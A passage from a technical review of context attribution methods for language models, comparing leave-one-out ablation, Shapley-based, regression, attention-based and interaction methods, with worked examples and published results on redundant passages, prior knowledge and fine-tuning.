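Many of the relevant paragraphs may not test whether sentence effects add up. If one sentence carries the fact and the other three have no effect, the sum equals that sentence's effect, which will be close to the paragraph's effect almost regardless of what the model does. Such cases are probably common. On news summaries and encyclopedia questions, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues found that even in texts with many sentences, only a few changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when removed.

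The AttriBoT experiments also show that a high Pearson correlation can occur alongside ranking errors. The leave-one-out effects of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model's ten highest-ranked sentences included only 85% of the larger model's outliers. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was still 0.88.

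Computing a Spearman correlation separately for each prompt, or repeating the Pearson correlation on the distractors alone, would answer the question better. Scientific papers would be a harder test of addition than HotpotQA, because several paragraphs of one section can build a single argument. Liu and colleagues use such papers in other experiments, with paragraphs as the small units and sections as the large ones.

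The choice of output score could also change the result. ContextCite's linear formula assumes that effects add up in log-odds, while the 0.97 refers to log-probability. If two sentences each raise the log-odds of an answer by 4, from −2 with neither to 6 with both, then removing one lowers the log-odds by 4 and removing both lowers them by 8. The log-probability falls by about 0.12 when one sentence is removed and by 2.12 when both are, which is roughly nine times the sum of the separate effects. The two scales nearly coincide when the response has a low probability, as most long responses do, so this problem mainly affects short answers that the model is very confident in.

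### Learned token scores added up over sentences

AT2 offers closer evidence about summing token scores. A large model has many attention heads. AT2 learns one weight $\theta_h$ for each head $h$ and gives token $i$ the score

$$\phi_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,i},$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the token, averaged over the tokens of the response. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The weights can be negative, so the token scores can be too.

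Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry learned the weights from ablations. For each of 2,000 prompts, they deleted a random half of the tokens 32 times. They then adjusted the weights to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the log-odds of the response. This took about 64,000 runs of the model, but afterwards AT2 can score a new response without any deletions.

They then tested AT2 on 400 prompts from each of several datasets. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini for summarization and question answering. With DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, they traced final answers back to the model's written reasoning. AT2 consistently did better than the gradient norm and averaged attention, and about as well as a ContextCite-style regression fitted separately to each response using a substantial number of deletions.

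The method was trained only on deletions of single tokens, but it also did well on sentences. Summed token scores can therefore rank sentences well on natural prompts.

This result was not guaranteed, because random deletion of tokens almost never removes a whole sentence. A regression on such deletions can therefore miss an effect that any one of the sentence's tokens is enough to produce. AT2 learns from the same kind of deletion, but it may avoid the problem because it doesn't fit a free coefficient for every token. It uses the same weights for all prompts, and the attention in a particular prompt determines how much credit each token gets. Alternatively, such extreme redundancy within a sentence may be rare.

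AT2's success doesn't transfer directly to integrated gradients or SHAP, because AT2 is trained to agree with ablation and those methods aren't. AT2 scores also have no fixed units, since doubling every weight would leave their correlation with ablation effects unchanged. Their sum can therefore rank two sentences but can't predict how far the log-probability will fall when a sentence is removed. If most of the learned weights are positive, little cancels within a sentence, and the test provides less information about signed scores than the formula suggests.

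In a practical test on 4,000 HotpotQA questions, the researchers summed AT2 scores over whole passages, kept only the highest-scoring passages, and had the model answer again. The answers were more accurate than with the full prompt, and the improvement was larger than when passages were chosen by averaged attention or by a regression with 32 deletions. This version of AT2 had learned its weights from HotpotQA.

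This test measures whether the new answer is correct, while ablation measures how much removing a passage changes the original answer. If a passage misled the model, removing it would make the original wrong answer less likely, so ablation would rank the passage high and pruning would mistakenly keep it. Pruning still helped overall, probably because most passages in HotpotQA are irrelevant and discarding them removes distractions.

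### LIME and SHAP with sentences and phrases as the pieces

A HotpotQA prompt in the AttriBoT experiments has about 1,249 tokens but only 41 sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that a LIME-like regression can give good results with five or ten samples per piece of text. For this prompt, that means more than 6,000 model runs if each piece is a token, but about 200 to 400 if each piece is a sentence. To limit the number of runs, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score units larger than tokens directly.

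They compare leave-one-out, C-LIME (their variant of LIME) and L-SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from deletions near the unit in question. The units are sentences, some of which they divide into phrases for summaries and into words for question answering. They also test PartitionSHAP, which chooses its own spans of tokens, with at least as many model runs.

The rankings are compared by removing the highest-ranked units in order and plotting how far the output moves from the original. The table gives the area under this curve until 20% of the tokens are removed, and a larger area is better. Because the limit is a share of tokens, a long unit uses up more of it, so this measure penalises length bias more than the top-$k$ drop does. Areas are comparable only within a row because the output score differs between models.

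| Data and model | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
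| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 38.5 |

XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are sets of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD consists of questions about encyclopedia paragraphs. Leave-one-out was usually within 5% of the better of C-LIME and L-SHAP, and never more than about 10% behind. When the text is split into sentences or phrases, replacing leave-one-out with a LIME-like or SHAP-like method seems to change little about how influential the top-ranked text is.

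Part of this agreement arises because C-LIME and L-SHAP delete only a few units at a time, so most of the texts they test are close to the original, as in leave-one-out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran a version of ordinary LIME on DistilBART's XSUM summaries with the same units and the same number of model runs, and C-LIME was clearly better. This is consistent with the earlier worry that LIME is fitted mostly to texts unlike the ones an ablation produces.

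PartitionSHAP had a smaller area than leave-one-out in seven of the eight rows. It also used different spans, so this result isn't evidence against adding SHAP scores within a sentence. The spans may have cut across phrases, or PartitionSHAP may have needed more runs to estimate the scores well.

Methods with similar areas can also give different scores. Participants in an 88-person survey judged C-LIME's explanations more faithful than L-SHAP's, even though the two methods had almost the same area for the model and dataset used (13.6 and 13.8). The participants saw colour-coded scores for the whole text, while the area depends only on which units rank first.

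Asking the model to rank its own input worked less well, except with DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, where the ranking had an area of 13.5, the same as leave-one-out. For Granite-3.3-8B, a much smaller model, the area was 7.1, compared with 16.9 for leave-one-out based on the probability of the output.

The choice of output score strongly affected the rankings. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use one of five scores to measure how similar the new text is to the original. They ranked the same units with the same method, changing only the output score. The Spearman correlation between rankings based on log-probability and rankings based on a similarity score was 0.43 to 0.58 for C-LIME on XSUM, and 0.44 to 0.47 for L-SHAP on SQuAD. A study that compared summed token scores for log-probability with an ablation measured by text similarity could therefore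 find a large disagreement that summing did not cause.

### Sentences compared with words

The proofs suggest that methods should agree more on larger units. Summed Shapley values, group Shapley values and ablation differ only in how they count interactions between units. When the units are sentences instead of words, many of those interactions fall inside a single unit, where all three methods count them the same way.

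The ContextCite experiments provide some support. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues used single words as the pieces when they applied the method to Llama-3-8B on DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. ContextCite still matched or beat the baselines, but its LDS was lower than with sentences. They suggest this is because a statement may depend on many words, which makes a formula with few nonzero coefficients less suitable, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

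The highest-scoring words in an example can depend on each other. In a statement about a 26-yard field goal by Joe Nedney, the top two were *26* (7.28) and the kicker's name (6.42), and neither is much use without the other.

The sentence experiments used different datasets, so their results may differ because of the task as well as the unit. Questions that require arithmetic, for example, may have stronger interactions whichever unit is scored. Scoring one set of prompts by words, phrases, sentences and paragraphs, with the same methods each time, would separate the effect of the unit from that of the task. AT2's good results on both tokens and sentences suggest that the choice of unit doesn't always make a large difference.

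### Averaged scores and attribution graphs

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the prompt can affect the answer through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* averages token scores into sentence scores and also tries to trace this indirect influence. Its method, CAGE, scores how much each piece of generated text depends on the prompt and on earlier generated text. If the answer depends on a line of reasoning that in turn depends on a passage in the prompt, the passage receives credit in proportion to the product of the two links' weights.

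This method addresses the problem that made erasure fail in Ye and colleagues' chain-of-thought test, where they deleted the decisive demonstration but left the model's written reasoning in place. With Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method improved the faithfulness of existing attribution methods by up to 40% on average. The gain comes from following influence through the reasoning, so it doesn't show that averaging is better than summing.

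CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, because negative links would make the products change sign and cancel. It then rescales the scores so that the scores for everything that influenced a given piece of text add up to 1.

Setting negative scores to zero before combining tokens can give a different result from doing so afterward. Two tokens that score +3 and −3 combine to 0, but if the −3 is set to zero first, their sum is 3 and their average is 1.5. In either order, the final score can't be negative, so it can't identify a passage that made the response less likely, although ablation would give that passage a negative effect.

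Rescaling scores to percentages hides how much the prompt mattered. In one of the ContextCite examples, Llama-3-8B answers that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The two highest-scoring sentences in his encyclopedia article score only 0.0391 and 0.0127, so removing them would hardly change the answer, perhaps because the model already knew it. If these were the only positive scores, rescaling would turn them into 75% and 25%, making the first sentence look far more important than it was.

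## Evidence on the limits of ablating one example at a time

Ablation correctly measures an example's net effect by definition. But people also use it to decide which examples deserve credit, which ones the model relied on and which ones to keep. Ablating one example at a time can give the wrong answer to all three questions.

### When either of two passages is enough

Suppose passages A and B state the same fact, and the output rises by 1 if at least one of them is present. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other remains, but removing both lowers the output by 1. In the decomposition from the earlier proofs, A and B each have a term of 1, and the pair has a term of −1. Ablating one passage at a time adds the whole pair term to each passage's own term, which gives each a score of 0, while the group Shapley value adds half of it, which gives each 0.5.

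Summed Shapley values are also 0.5 each if the fact takes up the same number of tokens in both passages. Here these sums are more useful than ablation because they show that the two passages together account for an effect of 1. Someone who deleted every passage with an ablation effect of 0 would delete both and lose the answer. Gradients at the full prompt fail in the same way as ablation, since slightly weakening one passage changes nothing while the other is present.

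The sum still depends on length, but when the passages are redundant it favors the shorter one. If the model needs nine tokens of A to read the fact but only one token of B, then B's token completes the fact first in nine out of ten random orders, so B's summed score is 0.9 and A's is 0.1. When the model needed both passages, the nine-token passage got 0.9.

Which score is better for choosing passages depends on how many one can keep. Add a passage C that raises the output by 0.4 regardless of the others:

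| Passages kept | Chosen by summed or group Shapley values | Chosen by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| One | A or B, output 1 | C, output 0.4 |
| Two | A and B, output 1 | C and either A or B, output 1.4 |

When examples A and B contain the same fact, ablating one example at a time undervalues the first copy, while Shapley values overvalue the second. Neither ranking works both for choosing the first copy and for deciding whether to add the second, because the value of A depends on whether B is already included.

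The same problem arises in paying for training data. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) considers two copyright owners with nearly identical data. Both would have leave-one-out scores near zero and might receive no royalties, even if the model depended on their data. The paper proposes using Shapley values instead.

### Copies in real documents

Retrieved passages often repeat each other, because a search system selects them for the same query. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often facts are repeated in two benchmarks of questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. In one, 19.5% of the test questions required a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as evidence. In the other, which has 15 retrieved candidates per question, 52% of questions had a required fact supported by more than one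 candidate. A language model made the annotations, and two human reviewers checked a sample. The errors they found were mostly missed copies, so the true rates are probably higher.

The researchers then hid the evidence. Each input had six pages, which for 59 facts included both the marked location and a copy. Another 98 facts, for which they had found no copy, served as controls. The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly before anything was hidden.

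| Model | Copied facts answered correctly | Still correct with the marked location hidden | Still correct with every known copy hidden | Controls still correct with the marked location hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

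Of the correct answers about copied facts, 41% to 56% stayed correct when one location of the fact was hidden but became wrong when every location was hidden. Hiding random lines covering the same area changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of answers, so damage to the page doesn't explain the result.

The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose facts with copies, so these percentages don't show how often ablation fails on ordinary prompts. The test also checks only whether the answer stays correct. Measuring log-probability might show that the model became less certain after losing one copy, even if its answer didn't change.

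Some answers survived even when every known copy of the value was hidden, partly because the value was still visible in a figure or logo. This also affected the controls. GPT-6.1 Sol's answer survived in 19 controls, and in 14 of those the fact was still somewhere in the input.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, provide similar evidence for passages. They gave models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six relevant segments of text, and measured how much the full context improved accuracy. With Qwen3-32B, the segment that AttriBoT's leave-one-out approximation ranked highest recovered 56% of this gain alone. Removing it from the full context reduced the gain by only 7%. For the highest-ranked segment of another removal-based method, TracLLM, the figures were 86% and 25%.

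We would expect this pattern if the passages were redundant, since a redundant passage is enough by itself but unnecessary alongside the others. But the estimates look noisy for some combinations. With Llama-3-8B and TokenShapley, keeping three segments recovered less of the gain (30%) than keeping two (59%).

One remedy is to remove all copies of a fact together, which requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, search for other places that might state it, and check each one. Hiding the places the model accepted closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding every annotated location. A simpler method, which hid every block containing the same key words or numbers, removed the answer at least as well but hid three times the area, so it would be harder to tell whether the answer changed because the fact was missing or because something else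 was.

Removing all copies of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. A Shapley value can't show this either, because it splits the credit equally between interchangeable passages.

### Changes in number, order and position

Deleting an example also shortens the prompt, moves later examples to new positions, and may put a different example next to the question. The measured effect includes the effects of all these changes.

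Suppose a model adds up the contributions of ten demonstrations but counts the last one twice. The first eight contribute 0.1 each, the ninth −0.1 and the tenth 0.1, so the output is 0.9. Deleting the tenth lowers the output to 0.6, a drop of 0.3. Only 0.2 of this comes from losing the tenth demonstration. The other 0.1 arises because the harmful ninth demonstration is now last and counts twice. The drop of 0.3 is therefore the correct effect of the deletion, but it overstates how useful the tenth demonstration's content is.

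The number of examples can matter too. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested when models answer from memory instead of from retrieved passages. Going from zero to four demonstrations in the prompt raised the share of answers from memory from 5.4% to 12.6%. If that increase were spread evenly, each demonstration would add about 1.8 percentage points just by being there. Changing the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no detectable difference.

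The effect of demonstration order depends on the model. In *DemoShapley*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024) report that reordering the demonstrations hardly changed ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's predictions in one set of tests, so they ran those tests on GPT-J-6B, an older and smaller model. They suggest that ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo had already seen both datasets in training.

Several methods separate an example's content from its position, but each changes what is measured. Replacing an example with another of the same length keeps the number of examples and their positions fixed, but measures the example's value relative to its replacement. Blocking attention to the example also keeps positions fixed, but leaves a gap where the example was. Averaging over many orders removes the influence of any one position, but an example that adds 0.3 when it is last and subtracts 0.3 when it is first could get a score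 of 0. Changes in position do not explain the survival rates in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, because the grey boxes over the page images left their order and layout unchanged.

### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 from the question alone and 0.97 with a retrieved passage. Removing the passage lowers the probability by only 0.02, because the model also remembers the answer from training and ablating the passage leaves that memory intact.

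Shapley values helped with duplicate passages because some of the subsets they average over contained neither copy, but they don't help here because the model's memory is present in every subset. With the question kept in place, the scores of all the passages must add up to the same 0.02, whether we compute them by group or sum them over tokens. Prior knowledge therefore makes ablation harder to interpret, but it isn't a reason to prefer a summed score.

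A small effect from deleting a passage also doesn't show that the model ignored it. Abbas and colleagues tested this by editing passages instead of deleting them. They took a value from the answer, usually a date, replaced it with a false one everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. They counted the new answer as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value, and from the passages if it gave the false one.

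Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the tested answers. For 191 of these (87%), it gave the false value after the passages were edited. Deleting all the passages would have left these answers available from memory, but the model followed the passages when they contained a different value.

Editing also has limits, because the result depends on how implausible the false value is. For the same model, 4.6% of answers were counted as coming from memory when the date moved by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's output included an objection to the source over the conflict. The test also measures what a model does when passages contradict its memory, whereas in ordinary use they mostly agree with it.

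Abbas and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could distinguish answers that came from memory from those that came from the passages. They used AUROC, the probability that a method correctly orders one randomly chosen answer of each kind, where 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out scored only 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. ContextCite's regression, with 64 random deletions per answer, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.541 for leave-one-out. Removing several passages at once didn't solve the problem, as one would expect if the model can still answer from memory whichever passages are removed. They suggest redundant passages as another reason, since an answer can survive the removal of one passage if another supports it.

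The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact token that carried the disputed value. Their AUROC averaged about 0.79. But these methods mostly detect whether the model could already produce the value without the passages. Among the answers that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without them, the AUROC of Abbas and colleagues' method fell to 0.651.

### The effect of teaching the model the content first

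In a study published in July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested how attribution scores change after a model is trained on some of the text in its context. They fine-tuned three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 questions, they built a context from three segments of those texts and three segments of texts the model had not seen during fine-tuning. They then compared the scores from four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning.

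ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which rely on the response's log-probability, tended to give lower scores after fine-tuning. Scores from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations, changed only slightly. The rankings changed for all four methods. Trinh and colleagues compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning using rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. The overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.56.

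If the rankings cover the six segments, two random rankings would have an expected overlap of about 0.33 with the same settings, so some of the rankings in that range agreed hardly better than chance.

Part of the disagreement could come from noise in the methods, or from changes to the model other than the new knowledge. Scoring the same model twice would show how much agreement is possible, and fine-tuning on unrelated text would show how much fine-tuning alone disrupts the rankings.

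Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give consistent scores, because a segment that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same content. This requirement is reasonable if the score should reflect the knowledge in the segment, but wrong if it should measure the segment's net effect. Removing a passage does less harm when the model has already learned the fact in it, so a lower score is correct.

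They also used the scores to label each segment's content as either already in the model's weights or new to it. Accuracy stayed near chance (50%), with a best result of 52%. But the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any context, so removing even a segment it had never seen may have little effect. The scores may be near zero for both kinds of segment, in which case the test shows little about how well the methods measure the effect of removal.

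### Shapley values for demonstrations

DemoShapley, Xie and colleagues' method, treats demonstrations as the players in a Shapley calculation and also averages over their order. It draws several demonstrations at random from a pool and puts them in random order. Starting from a prompt with only the instructions, it adds them one at a time and records how much performance changes at each step. It repeats this with new samples and orders, then scores each demonstration by the average change in performance when it is added.

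Performance here means accuracy on a set of development questions, so the score measures how useful a demonstration is in general. To explain one answer, a researcher could replace accuracy with that answer's log-probability.

Each round requires one model call per demonstration for each development question, so 500 rounds with ten demonstrations and 100 questions require 500,000 calls. The prompt without demonstrations adds another 100. Sampling is necessary because ten demonstrations have 1,024 subsets but nearly 10 million ordered selections.

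Xie and colleagues compared DemoShapley with leave-one-out by choosing demonstrations from one dataset and testing GPT-J-6B on another:

| Test set and number of demonstrations | DemoShapley | Leave-one-out | Random | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ Contrast, 16 | 56.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% | 50.2% |
| BoolQ Contrast, 32 | 58.2% | 56.4% | 53.1% | 50.2% |
| Financial sentiment, 16 | 65.2% | 59.4% | 53.2% | 55.3% |
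| Financial sentiment, 32 | 67.4% | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.3% |

DemoShapley did better in all four settings. This fits the idea that leave-one-out undervalues demonstrations that overlap with others. A simpler explanation is that leave-one-out scores may be noisier, because they compare a complete prompt with one that lacks a single demonstration, while DemoShapley averages over many prompts. The results also have no error bars, and random selection changed by about 3 points between 16 and 32 demonstrations. A direct test of redundancy would add a second copy of a demonstration to the prompt and measure how much each method's score for the original falls.

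DemoShapley still relies on a single average to describe each demonstration. Xie and colleagues found that adding too many high-scoring demonstrations sometimes lowered performance, even when all their scores were positive. They also propose a version that gives more weight to short prompts, whereas leave-one-out puts all the weight on the longest prompt. If two demonstrations are interchangeable, giving more weight to short prompts moves each score from 0.5 towards 1.

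Shapley values for retrieved documents are similarly demanding to compute. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also calls it unrealistic to assume that documents are independent, because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces computation by scoring sources instead of removing them. A language model divides the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The method then computes exact Shapley values, valuing any set of sources by its highest score on each point. If two sources support a point with scores of 1 and 0.6, they get 0.7 and 0.3. With $m$ sources and $n$ key points, scoring takes $mn$ model calls, or only $m$ or $n$ if one prompt asks for several scores. But the method measures how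 well a source supports the answer, so a source can get full credit even if the model that wrote the answer never used it.

### Linear models fitted to random removals

ContextCite, which fits a regression to the results of random sentence deletions, needed 32 to 256 model runs per response in its published tests. With two interchangeable passages, an unpenalised fit to all four combinations gives each passage a coefficient of 0.5. The fit correctly predicts that removing both lowers the score by 1, but wrongly predicts that removing one lowers it by 0.5.

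The fit gets worse with more copies. A passage changes the output only when all the other copies are missing. If each copy is deleted independently with probability 1/2, each of the $r$ copies has a coefficient of $1/2^{r-1}$. With five copies, each coefficient is 1/16 and the total is about 0.31, while the Shapley values are 1/5 each and add up to 1.

Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the text version of their inputs, with 128 random deletions. When a copy was present, the block with the marked evidence scored about a third as high as a comparable block without a copy. The formula gives half for two copies and a quarter for three, so a third is plausible. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as the score of the single block in the controls.

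The evidence block's average rank also fell from 2.7 to 13.0. Splitting the credit between two or three copies should lower its rank by only a place or two, which means many irrelevant blocks must have scored higher. The smaller coefficients were probably harder to distinguish from noise. Yuan and colleagues found that the rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 deletions.

### Recovering interactions between passages

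A linear model can't represent "either A or B is enough". Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, fit a formula that includes interactions. They write the output as

$$f(\mathbf{m}) = \sum_{\mathbf{k}} (-1)^{\langle \mathbf{m}, \mathbf{k} \rangle} F(\mathbf{k}),$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ marks which pieces of the input are present, and each $\mathbf{k}$ marks a set of pieces. The sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the pieces in that set are present. This is a Fourier transform for on-off switches. For two interchangeable passages, the constant term is ¾, and the terms for A, for B and for the pair are all −¼. These four numbers reproduce the output for every combination.

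With $n$ pieces there are $2^n$ terms, so SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and that each of these involves few pieces. It chooses its deletions using an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message from a noisy signal. Each group of deletions mixes many terms. If one term dominates a mixture, the pattern of signs across related deletions identifies it. SPEX then subtracts that term and looks for others.

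The terms $m(T)$ from the earlier proofs describe the same interactions but are harder to estimate. Each adds and subtracts up to $2^{|T|}$ outputs, so independent noise in the outputs accumulates. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier method based on those terms failed in practice for this reason.

SPEX needs about $C\,2^b\,t \log n$ model runs, with $C = 3$, $b = 8$ and $t = 5$ in the paper's experiments. The table compares this with other procedures, assuming a base-2 logarithm. The middle column matches the average number of sentences in a HotpotQA prompt.

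| Procedure | 10 pieces | 41 pieces | 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 42 | 1,001 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 1,001 | 4,101 | 100,001 |
| SPEX | about 12,800 | about 20,600 | about 38,300 |
| Every subset | 1,024 | about 2 trillion | infeasible |

With these settings, testing every subset takes less computation than SPEX for up to 13 passages, but SPEX is useful for longer inputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor designed to need fewer model runs, describes SPEX as the first robust interaction method to handle about 1,000 features, whereas an earlier general framework could handle only about 20.

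Kang and colleagues report that for large inputs, SPEX reconstructed model outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each piece separately. They tested each input with 10,000 random deletion patterns. Most such patterns remove about half the input, as with ContextCite's LDS, so the result doesn't directly measure how well SPEX predicts the effect of removing one passage.

Heavy redundancy also conflicts with SPEX's main assumption. If any one of $r$ passages is enough to produce the output, every combination of them has a nonzero term, and each term apart from the constant has size $1/2^r$. Ten copies produce 1,023 such terms, each smaller than 0.001. Random deletions would almost never remove all ten copies, so the output would hardly change. SPEX is therefore better suited to two or three overlapping passages than to a fact repeated in many passages.

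### How many calls leave-one-out needs

Exact leave-one-out takes little compute for ten demonstrations but a lot for thousands of pieces. When testing AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues cut each page in one dataset to ten paragraphs because exact leave-one-out was impractical for pages with very many sources.

In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of calls need not grow with the length of the prompt. They give each token a weight $w_i$ from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and write the output as a Taylor series around the full prompt. The first-order coefficients describe small changes to single tokens, and the higher-order coefficients describe curvature and interactions. Let $T^{(r)}$ contain all the coefficients of order $r$. The main condition, *stability*, requires them to shrink quickly. The part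 that matters for the guarantee is

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha}{4^r} \quad \text{for every } r \ge 1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. Under this condition, the algorithm estimates every leave-one-out output to within a constant times $\varepsilon\alpha$, with 99% probability, using

$$O\!\left(\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right)$$

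calls. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second expression is about 215 times an unspecified constant, whether the prompt has 10,000 tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor for all stable functions.

Each call involves more than an ordinary run of the model, because the algorithm computes the gradient and then its higher derivatives in a random direction. This requires access to the model's weights. The algorithm combines results from many directions, discards extreme values, and exactly calculates the outputs whose estimates are most uncertain. This also works for whole passages if all the tokens in a passage share one weight.

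Stability can be a demanding condition. Take the earlier case where the output rises by 1 only when all ten tokens are present. If the output is the product of the ten values $1 - w_i$, the smallest possible $\alpha$ is about 2,500. An error of 0.1 would then need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00004 and roughly 80,000 calls, before accounting for the unspecified constant. If A's nine tokens share one weight and B's token has its own, $\alpha$ falls to about 11. The algorithm may do better in practice than this guarantee, but these values suggest that it suits passages better than tokens when interactions are strong.

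Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was small. They used Llama-3.2-1B and one prompt with 12 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. They calculated the exact effect of removing that passage and applied the method to the other 11. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability, but this doesn't show what happens at higher orders or on prompts with several relevant passages. For 12 passages, direct leave-one-out would probably have been faster.

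An estimate of leave-one-out that takes less compute still has the limits of leave-one-out. For two interchangeable passages, the output can be written as $1 - w_A w_B$, where each weight is 1 if its passage is removed and 0 if it is kept. Removing either passage alone leaves the product at 0, so both effects are exactly 0. The redundancy appears only in the product $w_A w_B$. The algorithm's higher derivatives contain information about such products, but its final estimates keep only the effects of removing one piece at a time.
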